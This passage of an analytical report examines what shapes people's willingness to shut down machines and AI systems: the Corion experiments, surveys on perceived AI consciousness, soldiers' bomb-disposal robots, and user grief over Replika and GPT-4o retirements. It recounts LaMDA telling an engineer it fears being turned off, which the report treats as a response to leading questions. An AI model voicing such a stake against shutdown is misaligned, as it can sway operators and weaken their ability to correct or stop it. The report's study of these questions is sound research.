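*Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI* (Pauketat, Shank and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments in which the researchers described an imaginary assistant called Corion to 2,702 US adults. They wanted to separate the effects of autonomy (the capacity to govern oneself) from those of sentience (the capacity to sense and feel). These roughly match agency and experience, the dimensions of mind perception introduced earlier.

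All participants read that Corion did calculations and searched for information, along with seven statements about its autonomy, its sentience or both. The autonomous Corion "can turn themselves on at any time", and it stopped its calculations to read about wind and heat. The non-autonomous one stayed off until someone needed another calculation. The sentient Corion felt intense pleasure at a cool breeze, while the non-sentient one felt nothing. Everyone then read that Corion's boss had blamed it for a mistake and made it work overtime after its colleagues could stop.

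Participants next used seven-point scales to rate how much they agreed with statements about AI. Six statements measured support for treating AIs well, including "Physically damaging robots/AIs without their consent is wrong". Three measured perceived harm, such as "Robots/AIs may be harmful to future generations of people". Another three measured support for bans on advanced AI, which the researchers call caution. One of these was "I support a global ban on the development of AI-enhanced humans".

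| Experiment | Description varied | Support for treating AIs well | Perceived harm | Support for bans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (254 people) | Autonomy | Higher | Higher | No clear effect |
| 2 (256 people) | Sentience | Slightly higher (p = 0.054) | Higher | Higher |
| 3 (741 people) | Autonomy | Higher | Higher | No clear effect |
| 3 (741 people) | Sentience | Higher | No clear effect | Lower |
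| 4 (1,451 people) | Autonomy | Higher | Higher | No clear effect |
| 4 (1,451 people) | Sentience | Higher | No clear effect | No clear effect |

Sentience made people more protective of AIs, though the evidence for this was weak in the smaller experiment, and it did not reliably make AI seem more harmful. Autonomy made AI seem more harmful every time, but it also made people more protective. In the first experiment, autonomy raised support for treating AIs well by about 0.6 of a point and perceived harm by about 0.5. The two traits therefore may not push shutdown decisions in opposite directions.

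A system's autonomy could therefore affect both sides of the shutdown rule set out earlier. In that invented example, a plea led the operator to leave a system on at an 8% risk of harm. If the system's autonomy also raised the operator's estimate of the risk to 10%, the expected loss of 10 would exceed the combined cost of 9, and the operator would shut it down.

The effects on these attitudes were small. In the largest experiment, autonomy accounted for about 0.3% of the variation in perceived harm, and autonomy and sentience each accounted for about 2% of the variation in support for treating AIs well. Support was not clearly higher for a Corion with both capacities than for a Corion with one. If that holds for real systems, adding emotional language to an already autonomous agent might do little to make an operator more morally reluctant to shut it down.

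Fear also did not lead to support for action, since autonomy never changed support for bans. The effect of sentience on support for bans was inconsistent. Pauketat and colleagues suggest that news coverage after ChatGPT's release may have changed people's reactions between the second and third experiments. They also suspected that labelling autonomy and sentience separately had confused people who think of them as one, so they removed the labels from the fourth experiment, and the effect on bans disappeared.

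These experiments have a more basic limit as evidence about shutdown. Participants judged Corion's mind, but the statements about treatment, harm and bans referred to "robots/AIs" in general. An operator deciding whether to shut down one system may trust it while fearing AI as a whole. The description of the autonomous Corion also combined several abilities, including control over its own power. People can't reliably keep a machine off if it can turn itself back on, and the results don't show how much of the added fear came from that ability.

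### How many people see a mind in ChatGPT

Reports that most people think AI is conscious usually go back to a 2024 study by Clara Colombatto and Steve Fleming. According to the University of Waterloo, they asked a stratified sample of 300 people in the US whether ChatGPT could have consciousness and other mental states. Live Science's *Most ChatGPT users think AI models have 'conscious experiences'* says participants read a short description of ChatGPT and answered on a scale from 1 to 100. About a third thought ChatGPT definitely had no subjective experience, while the other two-thirds thought it had at least some.

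The size of that majority depends on the scale. *The influence of mental state attributions on trust in large language models* (Colombatto, Birch and Fleming, 2025), a follow-up study, labelled the ends of a similar scale "clearly does not have conscious experiences" and "clearly has conscious experiences". Someone who thinks consciousness is very unlikely but can't exclude it will choose a low number above 1. Counting that person among those who see a mind in ChatGPT overstates what they meant. Colombatto goes further in the university's press release, saying that "for most of the general public, AI consciousness is already a reality".

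A question with fewer options produced different results. The Sentience Institute, which studies how people regard "digital minds", has run its Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) survey since 2021. *Prolific Data May Misestimate Some AI Attitudes* (Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis, 2026) reports results from the November and December 2024 wave, which surveyed a nationally representative sample of 1,099 US adults. When asked whether they believed that sentient robots or AIs exist, 17% said yes, 45% said no and 38% were not sure.

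The results of the two surveys are closer than they appear from the headline figures. In the AIMS survey, 55% of respondents did not rule out sentient AI, though only a minority said yes and the rest were unsure. In the other survey, about 67% did not rule out experience in ChatGPT. Uncertainty alone may affect shutdown decisions, because a person who thinks there is a small chance that a system can suffer has some reason to hesitate before erasing it.

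People can also see some consciousness in machines that aren't very human-like. In a survey of 100 people reported by Scott (2023), many perceived a degree of it in the language model GPT-3, a voice chatbot and a robot vacuum cleaner. This perception need not stop people from switching a machine off, since presumably few owners of robot vacuum cleaners hesitate to switch theirs off.

### Whether use leads people to see a mind

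Colombatto and Fleming also found that people who used ChatGPT more often tended to attribute more experience to it. This could mean that regular conversation makes a chatbot seem conscious, or equally that people who already see a mind in it enjoy using it more. Some other trait, such as enthusiasm for technology or loneliness, might increase both. A one-time survey can't distinguish between these explanations.

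The 2024 AIMS data give a reason to doubt that familiarity with AI is enough to make people believe that sentient AIs exist. The researchers gave the same survey to 1,510 people recruited through Prolific, a website that supplies participants for studies. Of these people, 64% had had a conversation with a robot or AI, compared with 29% of the nationally representative sample. Yet fewer of them believed that sentient AIs exist (11%, compared with 17%), and more said that none do (64%, compared with 45%).

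The two samples differed in many other ways. For example, the Prolific group was more educated and less religious, and either difference could affect beliefs about machine minds. The comparison doesn't show that using AI makes people more sceptical, but it is evidence that Colombatto and Fleming's correlation doesn't hold for every group.

Whether use causes people to see a mind in a system, or the belief comes first, matters because operators use their systems every day. If use causes the belief, operators could become more reluctant to shut a system down over the months they work with it, and an employer might rotate staff to limit this. If the belief comes first, rotation would do little, and it would matter more who chooses to work with such systems. Researchers could test this by randomly assigning people with little experience of chatbots to use one daily for several months, and measuring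 their beliefs before and afterwards.

All participants in the Corion experiments came from Prolific, which also affects how far the results apply to the public. The 2024 comparison found significant differences between the samples on 82% of the AIMS items, with Prolific users expressing less moral concern for AI and seeing less risk in it. Random assignment still makes the comparisons between versions of Corion fair, but the average levels of sympathy and fear probably differ from those of the wider population.

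### Bans and mistreatment

In the 2024 AIMS survey, 66% of a representative US sample supported a global ban on developing sentience in robots and AIs, up from 62% in 2023 and 58% in 2021. These figures include people who agreed only "somewhat" and exclude those who had no opinion. Among Prolific users, the figure was 57%.

People might support that ban because they fear that a sentient machine would harm people, or because they fear that people would mistreat it. Those with the first fear would probably feel little regret about shutting down a system that seemed to have feelings, while those with the second might find it painful. The survey item doesn't separate these motives, but *Public Opinion on AI Safety* (Pauketat, Bullock and Anthis, 2023) reports relevant results from a supplementary survey of 1,099 US adults. People who supported bans tended to see AI as more threatening and to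 care less about how people treat it. Fear of AI therefore seems to be the more common motive.

The same supplement contains the AIMS statements that come closest to shutdown, though no statement in the set is about switching off or deleting a system. Participants rated the statements "Re-programming robots/AIs without their consent is wrong" and "Torturing robots/AIs is wrong", along with the statement about physical damage that the Corion experiments also used. Reprogramming is the nearest equivalent to shutdown because it can remove the personality a user knows, although the machine keeps running. But the wording "without their consent" implies that an AI could give or refuse consent, which may encourage people to think of it as a person.

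In the 2024 wave, the representative sample averaged 3.98 on the index of support for treating sentient AIs well, which is close to neutral on a seven-point scale. The averages were 4.72 for perceived threat and 4.82 for bans. Some statements are easier to agree with than others, so the gap is only a rough comparison. Still, these averages give little reason to expect that the public would generally object to shutting down a system that seemed dangerous.

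Opinions about AI have also changed less than the technology. Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) Survey*, compared 93 results from 2021 with those from spring 2023, after the release of ChatGPT, and found significant changes in only nine. People saw AI as more threatening and thought existing systems had more of a mind. Their support for protecting sentient AIs fell slightly, but the drop could be due to chance.

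The researchers warn that attention to the dangers of AI reduces concern for its welfare. People who fear AI more do tend to care less about its welfare. However, the same information can make a person both more fearful of AI and more protective of it. In the Corion experiments, describing the assistant as autonomous increased both attitudes.

### From an answer to a switch

A written description leaves out most of what might make an operator hesitate. Corion had a name and was referred to as "they" in every version, but it had no face or voice and never asked anyone for anything. In the experiment by Horstmann and colleagues, by contrast, the robot's spoken objection changed people's decisions. Surveys and scenarios may therefore underestimate the effect of a system that pleads. They could also overestimate sympathy, because respondents can express moral concern on a questionnaire without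 giving anything up.

The 2023 AIMS survey includes a rough test of whether a human-like appearance affects stated concern. Participants rated their moral concern for a range of AIs, from factory robots to exact digital copies of human brains. Ratings differed significantly between most pairs, but there was no detectable difference between virtual avatars and machine-like cleaning robots, or between human-like retail robots and animal-like companion robots. A human-like form therefore did not guarantee more concern, but each label also names a job. People may have cared less about a shop assistant than about a companion, which could have cancelled out any benefit of looking human.

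What people say about machines also poorly predicts what they do with them. Most of the reluctant participants in the mallet study agreed to hit the robot anyway, and few of the children who disapproved of Robovie's treatment spoke up. These results suggest that a survey could overstate how many operators would refuse to shut a system down.

Attitudes still predict behavior to some extent. The Hungarian students who liked robots more before meeting Nao were more likely to leave it on. Their questionnaire was about robots, and they faced a robot minutes later. An opinion about a global ban on sentient AI is much further from an operator's decision whether to shut down one malfunctioning agent when no supervisor can be reached.

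A better survey would describe a specific fault and ask people to choose a specific action. It could tell them that an agent has begun sending customers false invoices, state the chance that it will do so again, and ask whether they would stop it at once, restrict it or wait. Some participants, chosen at random, would also read that the agent had asked to keep running. Weeks later, the researchers could bring the same people into a laboratory and give them a working agent with the same fault. Comparing the two sets of decisions would show how well people can predict their own behaviour.

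## Reports from people who operate or test the systems

Soldiers, engineers and robot owners have described how they felt about machines they worked with, tested or lost. Their situations are closer to an operator's than those in any laboratory experiment, because the machines had real jobs and the decisions had real consequences. Their accounts can show that sympathy and attachment occur outside the laboratory, but not how often, because people retell the striking stories and nobody counts the uneventful shutdowns. The accounts also rarely show which cue caused the feeling, since a working machine may move, have a name and protect its users at the same time.

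### Bomb-disposal teams

Carpenter (2013), in *The Quiet Professional*, interviewed 23 US military bomb-disposal personnel (22 men and one woman) with an average of 13 years' service. They used remotely operated robots to inspect explosives and take them apart. The robots did not look like people or animals and were not designed to give social cues.

All 23 operators defined a robot as a tool or a machine. Many also talked about their own robots in ways they did not talk about other equipment. One soldier, whom Carpenter calls Brady, named his robot Elly and coaxed it with "C'mon honey" while it pulled explosives apart. Another called his Fido and looked after it as carefully as he did his teammates. Carpenter calls this mixture of attitudes the Robot Accommodation Dilemma. In her later book, she repeats that the operators rarely described their work with robots as they described successful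 work with people.

Much of the naming was a joke. Connor's team often slept in its truck, with the robot in the centre aisle, and the youngest member named it Danielle so that he would have "a woman to cuddle with at night". When a bomb destroyed Danielle, the team voted on a name for the replacement. Holland Michel introduces *The Professor of Robot Love*, an interview with Carpenter, by saying the research shows that soldiers often name their robots and even fall in love with them. In the interview, Carpenter calls the story about Danielle a joke and the operators' reactions normal.

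The joking complicates the media equation, which Nass and Moon based on mindless social responses, because Carpenter's participants knew they were treating a machine like a person and laughed about it. Jed, a Navy team leader, said that the younger of his two teams named its robots and the older one did not. If his memory is right, whether operators name a robot can depend as much on their team as on the machine.

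The operators' feelings about losing a robot were also mixed. Jed was angry that someone had blown up his robot, partly because he was now "one step closer" to having to leave the truck himself. He was also a little melancholy, and glad that the bomb had destroyed the robot and not a person. Ben, in the Air Force, felt a sense of loss, but far less than he would feel if a friend were wounded. After a bomb destroyed a friend's robot, a sign appeared at the base with the friend's name and the words "Why did you kill me? Why?"

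*Emotional attachment to robots could affect outcome on battlefield* (Armstrong) reports that some operators told Carpenter they had held a funeral for a robot. *Robots on the battlefield* (Armed Forces Journal, 2007) reports that soldiers gave their scout robots honorary promotions and "Purple Hearts", named after the US medal for troops wounded or killed in action. These ceremonies are weak evidence of grief because they could be jokes, although soldiers can also joke about a loss that bothers them.

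### Whether attachment changed their decisions

The operators said that the risk of losing a robot did not affect their decisions. One soldier said that the team used robots because robots were expendable. When Carpenter asked Brady whether he had ever held back to protect a robot, he answered "yes and no". He said he would always send the robot before a person, but each robot had its own quirks, and after four months with one he did not want to learn another's.

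Brady's reluctance reflects the trouble of getting used to a new robot, though it could easily be mistaken for affection. In the shutdown rule set out earlier, that trouble belongs in C, the practical cost, not M, the moral cost. Some of the operators' care for their robots was also practical. The owner of Fido kept its batteries charged because he knew that if something happened to the robot, "it was your turn".

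Carpenter is less sure that feelings made no difference. She told Armstrong, "If you feel emotionally attached to something, it will affect your decision-making." Her interviews do not establish this, and she says in her dissertation that she had less information about decisions than about feelings. The operators' denials are not conclusive either, because technicians who take pride in staying calm would not readily admit to risking a mission for a machine, and they may not have noticed a delay of a few seconds.

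Records of what operators did would be better evidence than their memories. Bomb-disposal robots sometimes lose their connection or get stuck, and a technician then has to walk towards the bomb to recover them. If attachment affects decisions, operators might go sooner to recover a robot they had named and used for months than a new one. The comparison would have to account for each robot's cost and how badly the team needed it.

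Even if the denials are accurate, they may not apply to shutdown, partly because the robots never asked to be spared. A bomb-disposal operator who spares the robot may also have to send a person instead, and hardly any affection for a machine could outweigh that. The danger of leaving a faulty AI agent running is often less visible, such as a small chance that it will leak customers' data.

Carpenter also found that some operators experienced the robot as an extension of themselves, a kind of bond that the theories of sympathy and trust do not cover. One called it "an extension of my hands", and others said they could tell who was driving a robot by the way it moved. When a robot failed, some felt that the failure reflected badly on them.

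Someone who has configured an AI agent and directed it for months could feel the same way, and might put off stopping it because doing so would mean admitting a personal failure. Making the agent less human-like would not necessarily help. Carpenter cites research by Groom, Takayama and colleagues (2009) suggesting that people more readily see a robot as an extension of themselves when it looks less human.

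### The officer who stopped a mine-clearing test

In a 2007 Washington Post article, Joel Garreau reported the best-known case of a real decision to stop a machine out of sympathy. The US military was testing a six-legged robot, built like a stick insect, that cleared landmines by stepping on them and lost a leg with each explosion. By the end it was dragging itself on its last leg. *Extending legal protection to social robots* (Darling, 2012) recounts that the colonel in command "could not stand the pathos" of the sight, called the test inhumane and ended it.

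The robot had no face, voice or name, so its movement and visible damage seem to have been enough to affect him. Garreau reports that the robot's designer, Mark Tilden, was instead delighted, because the machine was doing exactly what he had built it to do.

Sympathy made the colonel more willing to stop the machine, whereas it made some people in the Nao experiments less willing. The colonel thought the robot suffered by carrying on, so stopping it seemed kind. In the shutdown rule, the moral cost M would then be negative. With the invented figures used earlier (L = 100 and C = 5), an M of −4 lowers the threshold for stopping the system from a 5% probability of harm to (5 − 4) / 100, or 1%. People might therefore shut down an AI agent that appeared distressed while it worked sooner than one that appeared cheerful, even if the two were equally dangerous.

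The colonel also risked less by stopping the robot than Carpenter's operators would have. He was running a test, so presumably nobody had to walk through the minefield in the robot's place. Someone clearing a real road might have felt just as sorry for the robot and let it continue.

The evidence for this story is thin. Garreau does not name the colonel, who might have given other reasons for ending the test, and the details have changed in retelling. Zuckerman (2013), in *kate darling on robot ethics*, reports from a talk by Darling that the colonel stopped the test when the robot was down to "two or three legs".

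A later study, *Beyond the Uncanny Valley* (2025), suggests that the colonel's reaction was unusual. Participants watched videos of humans mistreating robots of different shapes, including a six-legged "spider". They often assessed the damage to the spider as engineers might. One called it excellent training in how a robot can keep working despite damage, and some said it was no big deal because the robot could not feel pain. Participants felt more empathy for the more human-like robots. But they were watching videos and had no responsibility for what happened, whereas the colonel could order the test to stop.

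Mamak and Kowalczewska (2023), in *Military robots should not look like a humans*, argue that a human-like appearance could endanger lives and so defeat the purpose of sending robots to war. The mine-clearing case suggests that avoiding a human shape would not be enough, since the colonel felt sympathy for a robot shaped like an insect.

### The engineer who thought a chatbot was a person

Blake Lemoine, an engineer at Google, tested whether the company's language model LaMDA produced hateful or discriminatory language. In June 2022, Nitasha Tiku reported in the Washington Post that Lemoine had come to believe LaMDA was a person. When he asked LaMDA what it was afraid of, it replied that it had a deep fear of being turned off, which "would be exactly like death for me".

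Google replied that its ethicists and technologists had reviewed Lemoine's concerns and found that the evidence did not support them. A spokesperson said that such systems imitate the exchanges found in millions of sentences and tend to go along with leading questions. Google put Lemoine on paid leave and dismissed him in July 2022, saying that his claims were wholly unfounded and that he had broken its data security rules.

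The published conversation supports Google's point about leading questions. Lemoine told LaMDA he assumed it would like more people at Google to know it was sentient, and asked whether that was true. It agreed. When Tiku asked LaMDA whether it thought of itself as a person, it said no and called itself a dialogue agent. Lemoine said it had given her the answer she wanted because she had never treated it like a person. Under either explanation, a chatbot's emotional wording depends partly on what its user says to it, so a tester who half expects to find a person may see stronger human-like cues than a sceptical colleague would.

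LaMDA had no face or body, and the evidence that Lemoine published was text. The case shows that a chatbot's words can help to convince someone with technical training that it has a mind, although Lemoine said that his religious beliefs also shaped his conclusion. The bomb-disposal operators treated their robots as companions without believing that the robots had minds, but Lemoine believed that LaMDA had one and urged Google to ask for its consent before experimenting on it. An operator can joke about a robot's death without working any differently, but one who sincerely believes that shutdown kills a person has a moral reason to refuse.

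Nobody had asked Lemoine to shut LaMDA down, so the case does not show what he would have done. Google said that hundreds of its researchers and engineers had talked with LaMDA and that it knew of no one else who had made claims like his. If "hundreds" means at least 200, at most 0.5% of them were known to have made such claims, which gives a very rough idea of how rare his view was. This figure excludes anyone who had similar thoughts and kept quiet, and it dates from 2022, when few people had talked with a fluent chatbot for long.

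Even a rare belief could prevent a shutdown that needed many people's approval. Suppose each of 20 people has an independent 0.5% chance of refusing because of this belief. The chance that at least one refuses is 1 − 0.995²⁰, or about 10%. If any one of them could stop the system alone, the belief would hardly ever prevent a shutdown.

### The end of Opportunity, Jibo and Kuri

Many people have mourned robots they never operated. Oberlender and Erel describe a study by Carter and colleagues (2020) of Twitter posts about the deaths of celebrities and cats, and about the end of three robots. One was Opportunity, a NASA rover that stopped responding during a dust storm on Mars. The others, Jibo and Kuri, were home robots whose makers had left the business. People often used similar language for the robots and the humans. In most posts about the robots, they addressed the machine as "you" or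 called it "he" or "she".

Pronouns alone are poor evidence of attachment. Carpenter warns that operators may have called a robot "he" or "she" partly for convenience, and people also say that a phone has died without thinking it was alive. Speaking directly to a rover that cannot hear is slightly stronger evidence, but people also write tweets for other readers. People who felt nothing had no reason to post, so the tweets cannot show how common the feeling was.

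A journalist wrote the line "My battery is low and it's getting dark" to paraphrase technical data about the Opportunity rover's power supply and the darkness of the sky. Many people then shared it as the rover's last message. People can therefore attach emotional wording to a machine that produces no language, much as Darling, Nandy and Breazeal attached stories to the toys in their experiment.

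People also reacted strongly when vandals destroyed hitchBOT, a talking robot that hitchhiked. Oberlender and Erel report that people called it a killing and even a murder, and thought it morally wrong. Some of that anger was presumably about the vandalism itself, which would be wrong whatever the robot was like. A planned shutdown by a robot's owner would not provoke that kind of anger.

Unlike these mourners, owners whose robot breaks down have to decide whether it should stop, because they can pay for another repair or give up. Kamino and colleagues (2024) interviewed robot owners and the companies that sell and repair robots. They concluded, according to Oberlender and Erel's summary, that repairs also reflect the owner's relationship with the robot and attachment to it.

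In a second study, Kamino and colleagues (2025) found that owners often described repair in medical terms, such as "treatment" and "hospitalization". Companies kept owners informed about a robot's progress and offered funeral services for robots they could not repair. These firms earn money from owners' attachment, so they have a reason to encourage such language. They also deal with owners who cared enough to seek a repair, not with those who threw a broken robot away.

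The medical language suggests that attachment could make a temporary shutdown easier. An owner who thinks of a repair as treatment can hand over a beloved robot for weeks, because the treatment is for the robot's own good and the robot should come back. An operator might similarly find it easier to stop a faulty agent if a colleague called the stop a repair. That would not help with a permanent shutdown, and it could mislead the operator if nobody intended to restart the system.

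## What happened when companies changed or withdrew chatbots

The company that runs a chatbot can change or withdraw it without asking the people who talk to it every day, whereas the owner of a broken robot can decide whether to pay for another repair. Many users discover the loss at the same time, and some write about it publicly. Since 2023, researchers have collected tens of thousands of these posts, which document attachment on a larger scale than any experiment has.

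### Replika and Soulmate in 2023

In February 2023, Luka removed erotic roleplay from its companion app Replika after Italy's data protection authority raised concerns about risks to minors. The update also affected adult subscribers outside Italy, and some experienced it as a romantic rejection, according to the Harvard Gazette's *Chatbot attachment issues*. Users could still talk to their companions but described them as "cold", "hollow" and "lobotomized", according to Poonsiriwong and colleagues.

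Some of these bonds were probably years old. *Alignment Is Not Enough* (2026) reports that about half of Replika's users had designated their chatbot as a romantic partner. It also describes a study by Laestadius and colleagues that found signs of emotional dependence in 582 Reddit posts written between 2017 and 2021.

Another companion app, Soulmate, shut down a few months after the Replika update, and some users organised digital funerals. Jaime Banks found that users described the end as a deletion, a departure or a death. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) summarises what they did next. Those who thought of the companion as portable tried to "reincarnate" it on another service, while those who thought it was tied to the app mourned it as dead.

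### The replacement and return of GPT-4o

On 7 August 2025, OpenAI made GPT-5 the default model in ChatGPT and removed GPT-4o for most users. In *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, Wu (2026) used OpenAI's release records to work out that GPT-4o had been the default for 451 days. During the launch demonstration, OpenAI asked GPT-4o to write its own eulogy. This was presumably a joke, but it presented a product change as a death before most users had reacted.

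Users began protesting within hours, posting petitions and testimonials under the hashtag #keep4o. One student told OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that the new model was "wearing the skin of my dead friend". Within days, OpenAI brought GPT-4o back as an optional older model. The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026) reports that this option was for paying subscribers.

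Subscribers got GPT-4o back, but ChatGPT could still switch them to another model in the middle of a conversation about a sensitive or emotional topic. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, confirmed in September 2025 that this could happen whichever model the user had chosen. Users attached to GPT-4o might especially want it for such conversations.

### The retirement in February 2026

On 29 January 2026, OpenAI announced in its *Model Release Notes* that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February, along with GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini and o4-mini. OpenAI's *Legacy Model Access for Enterprise and Edu Users* confirms that the retirement took effect that day.

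Altman had promised "plenty of notice" before any retirement, according to TechBriefly's *OpenAI to retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT next month* (2026), but ordinary subscribers got 15 days. Business and education customers got about nine weeks, because they could keep using GPT-4o in Custom GPTs (versions of ChatGPT adapted to a particular task) until 3 April, according to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*. The longer period suggests that OpenAI planned more carefully for disruption to customers' work than for users' loss of a chatbot they were attached to.

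The model also remained available to developers through OpenAI's programming interface. Four days after the retirement, OpenAI withdrew the version that had been updated to match ChatGPT's, but an older, fixed version from November 2024 stayed, as Wu notes. Many users were mourning a model that was still running, though not necessarily in the version they knew or somewhere they could easily use it.

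OpenAI justified retiring GPT-4o partly by its low use, with "only 0.1% of users still choosing GPT‑4o each day" (*Retiring GPT-4o and older models*). Press reports differed on which users this percentage covered. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) wrote in Fortune of 0.1% of ChatGPT users, while MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Retires GPT-4o as It Consolidates ChatGPT Models* wrote of 0.1% of daily users, a smaller group. It is unclear from OpenAI's wording which is right.

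The denominator of the 0.1% figure matters because GPT-4o had come back only for paying users. If the figure refers to all users and, for illustration, one in 20 had a subscription, then 2% of those who could choose GPT-4o did so each day. The figure also represents many people on a large service, since 0.1% of every 100 million users is 100,000.

### How the mood changed on Reddit

De Freitas and colleagues, who also ran the experiments on how chatbots reply when users say goodbye, compared the Replika update with the release of GPT-5 in *Nature Human Behaviour*. They used 54,861 posts from Reddit forums about the two products, written in the 30 days before and after each change. They classified each post as positive, neutral or negative, identified its main emotion, and recorded whether it mentioned loss or mental health.

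The share of negative posts rose from 13% to 38% on the Replika forum and from 20% to 33% on the ChatGPT forum, the Harvard Gazette reports. Posts expressing sadness or anger about a loss also became more common. Users of both products wrote that their chatbot was "gone" or had become "someone else".

The timing leaves little doubt that the updates caused the change in mood, but the percentages do not show how many users were upset. Suppose a forum had 1,000 posts in the month before an update, 130 of them negative. If the number of other posts stayed at 870 the next month, about 400 extra negative posts would raise the negative share from 13% to 38%, and a few dozen angry people could write those by posting every other day.

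The larger rise on the Replika forum fits its focus on intimate relationships, but Luka also removed a feature abruptly, whereas OpenAI had advertised GPT-5 in advance and replaced the old model with a new one. Replika's users might therefore have been angrier even if the two groups had been equally attached.

Figures about mental health also depend on which posts researchers count. Among posts that expressed the loss of an attachment, about 20% on the Replika forum and 15% on the ChatGPT forum also mentioned mental health, with terms such as "depressed" or "can't cope". *Alignment Is Not Enough* cites a Harvard Business School working paper that counted all posts on the Replika forum. The share mentioning mental health rose fivefold in that study, from 0.13% to 0.65%, or about one post in 150. All these figures come from counting words, and none of the researchers assessed the people who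 wrote the posts.

De Freitas acknowledges that Reddit users choose to post and are more likely than others to be heavy users. He expects the average person to react in the same direction but less strongly. Testing this prediction would require surveying ordinary users before and after an update.

### Why people wanted GPT-4o back

The table covers three studies of what people in the GPT-4o protest had lost. It gives the share of posts that expressed an attachment in two of the studies, and the share that cited trust or a relationship as a reason for keeping the model in Wu's study.

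| | Lai | Wu | Naito |
|---|---|---|---|
| Period | 6–14 August 2025 | August 2025 to March 2026 | 8–9 August 2025 |
| Posts analysed | 1,482 | 57,419 | 150 |
| Source | #keep4o posts on X, in English | #keep4o posts on X, in 38 languages | Posts in Japanese and English, over 90% from X |
| Who classified them | Two researchers | The model GPT-4o mini | One researcher and a GPT-5 model |
| Share expressing attachment | 27% | 15% | 78% in Japanese, 38% in English |

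Lai distinguishes attachment from practical dependence, such as having built a workflow that relies on the model. About 13% of posts described practical dependence, half as many as expressed attachment. Almost half of the posts about practical dependence also expressed attachment. One user called GPT-4o a partner in a creative business and said that losing it without notice was a huge blow. Such a user would have reason to protest even without being fond of the model.

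Of the 1,482 posts, 611 fitted at least one of Lai's ten categories, and two-thirds of those expressed attachment to GPT-4o. That is about a quarter of all the posts. Neither figure shows what share of the protesters were attached to GPT-4o, because Lai counted posts rather than people, and the posts came from only 381 accounts.

Lai also tested whether anger about losing a choice went with a particular kind of protest. Posts that mentioned a loss of choice were more likely to use the language of rights (27.7%, compared with 14.9% of other posts), but not clearly more likely to mention friendship or grief. "I want to be able to pick who I talk to," one user wrote. The link was strongest in posts with words such as "forced" or "imposed". About half of these also used the language of rights, but there were only 31 of them. In the 41 posts that described a loss of choice more mildly, rights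 language was no more common than usual. People who complain of being forced are also likely to mention rights, so both may express the same complaint.

Wu followed the protest for eight months and found a wider range of reasons. Of the 22,879 posts that gave a reason, 37% cited trust or a continuing relationship, 31% the model's style or the quality of its answers, 29% users' rights and 28% the lack of an equal replacement. A post could have up to two reasons. The strongest overlap was between help tailored to the user and the relationship, with 63% of posts that cited tailored help also citing the relationship. This fits the idea that attachment can grow out of useful help, even if the system doesn't present itself as a friend.

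Few posts seem to have argued that retiring GPT-4o would wrong the model itself. Of the posts that made a specific demand, 46% wanted OpenAI to explain itself or take responsibility, 42% wanted access to GPT-4o, and only 12% concerned rights and welfare. That last category combines the treatment of AI with the rights of its users, so at most about 6% of all the posts Wu analysed openly demanded better treatment for the model. Others may have felt sorry for it without demanding anything on its behalf.

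These figures are provisional. To check the classification of reasons, a researcher who had not helped write the categories independently classified 200 posts, and Wu compared the results with the majority vote of five AI models. Agreement for the six main reasons, measured by Cohen's kappa, ranged from 0.52 to 0.80, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. Wu has not yet checked the classification of demands in the same way.

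### Japanese and English posts

Naito (2025), in *The GPT-4o Shock*, collected posts from the first 48 hours of the protest and found that 58 of 74 Japanese posts (78%) expressed attachment, compared with 29 of 76 English ones (38%). The English posts contained more jokes, insults and criticism of the company. Naito attributes the gap to whether people's culture leads them to see themselves mainly through their relationships or as independent.

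That explanation goes well beyond the data. The study did not measure how people saw themselves, and people who post in Japanese on X may differ from those who post in English in age, occupation or how they used ChatGPT. Someone who jokes about a loss may also feel the same way as someone who states the feeling openly.

The way Naito classified posts could have widened the gap. Naito put posts with an unclear emotional tone in the more emotional category, and these were more common in Japanese. The researcher and the AI model disagreed on 27 of the 150 posts. If all 27 were Japanese posts that Naito wrongly counted as attachment, the Japanese figure would fall to 42%, close to the English one. This is unlikely, since many of the disagreements involved English sarcasm and memes, but the true difference could be much smaller than 40 points.

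The paper also overstates how well the two coders agreed. It reports a kappa of 0.82, but the coders disagreed on 27 posts, so 82% is their raw agreement. Kappa corrects for chance agreement, and with these categories it should be about 0.70.

### Treating a chatbot as a person

Poonsiriwong and colleagues studied how people made sense of losing a chatbot. They used an AI model to find posts about endings in five Reddit forums on chatbots and companions, then read roughly 800 of them. They classed a user as strongly anthropomorphising a companion if the user called it "he" or "she", gave it a personal name or described it in terms normally reserved for human relationships.

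These users tended to write about heartbreak and grief. Those who called the chatbot "it" and discussed its functions tended to be annoyed at a broken service. The researchers looked for exceptions, such as people who used impersonal language but were heartbroken, but do not say how many they found.

Grief may lead people to choose more personal words, so the pattern does not show that seeing a chatbot as a person makes its loss more painful. A phrase such as "losing a soulmate" also expresses both strong anthropomorphism and strong emotion. To separate the two, researchers would need posts that the same people wrote before the change.

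Many users thought of the companion as separate from the company's technology. One complained that "they", the company, were tearing the companion apart, as if it were someone living on the company's servers. People who saw the companion as intact but trapped asked for ways around the restrictions, while those who thought it had changed permanently were more likely to look back on the relationship and accept the loss. One user kept feeding old conversations into new chats, watched the companion "die" again each time and called the habit an addiction.

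People may find a reversible shutdown easier to accept, but someone who believes a system can come back may also keep trying to bring it back. An operator who has paused a faulty agent could be similarly tempted to restart it before anyone has found the fault.

Other users prepare for such changes. *Negotiating Relationships with ChatGPT* (2026) draws on 13 interviews, 43 survey responses and more than 41,000 Reddit posts and comments. It describes people who write standing instructions to keep a companion's behaviour the same after a model update. If such instructions work, withdrawing a model may not end the behaviour that led the company to withdraw it.

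The protesters in Lai's study usually treated their companion as inseparable from GPT-4o. "Without the 4o, he's not Rui," one wrote. Poonsiriwong and colleagues found this view in only a small minority. Lai probably found it more often because the study looked at posts under a campaign hashtag, and people who believed they could move their companion elsewhere had less reason to campaign for one model.

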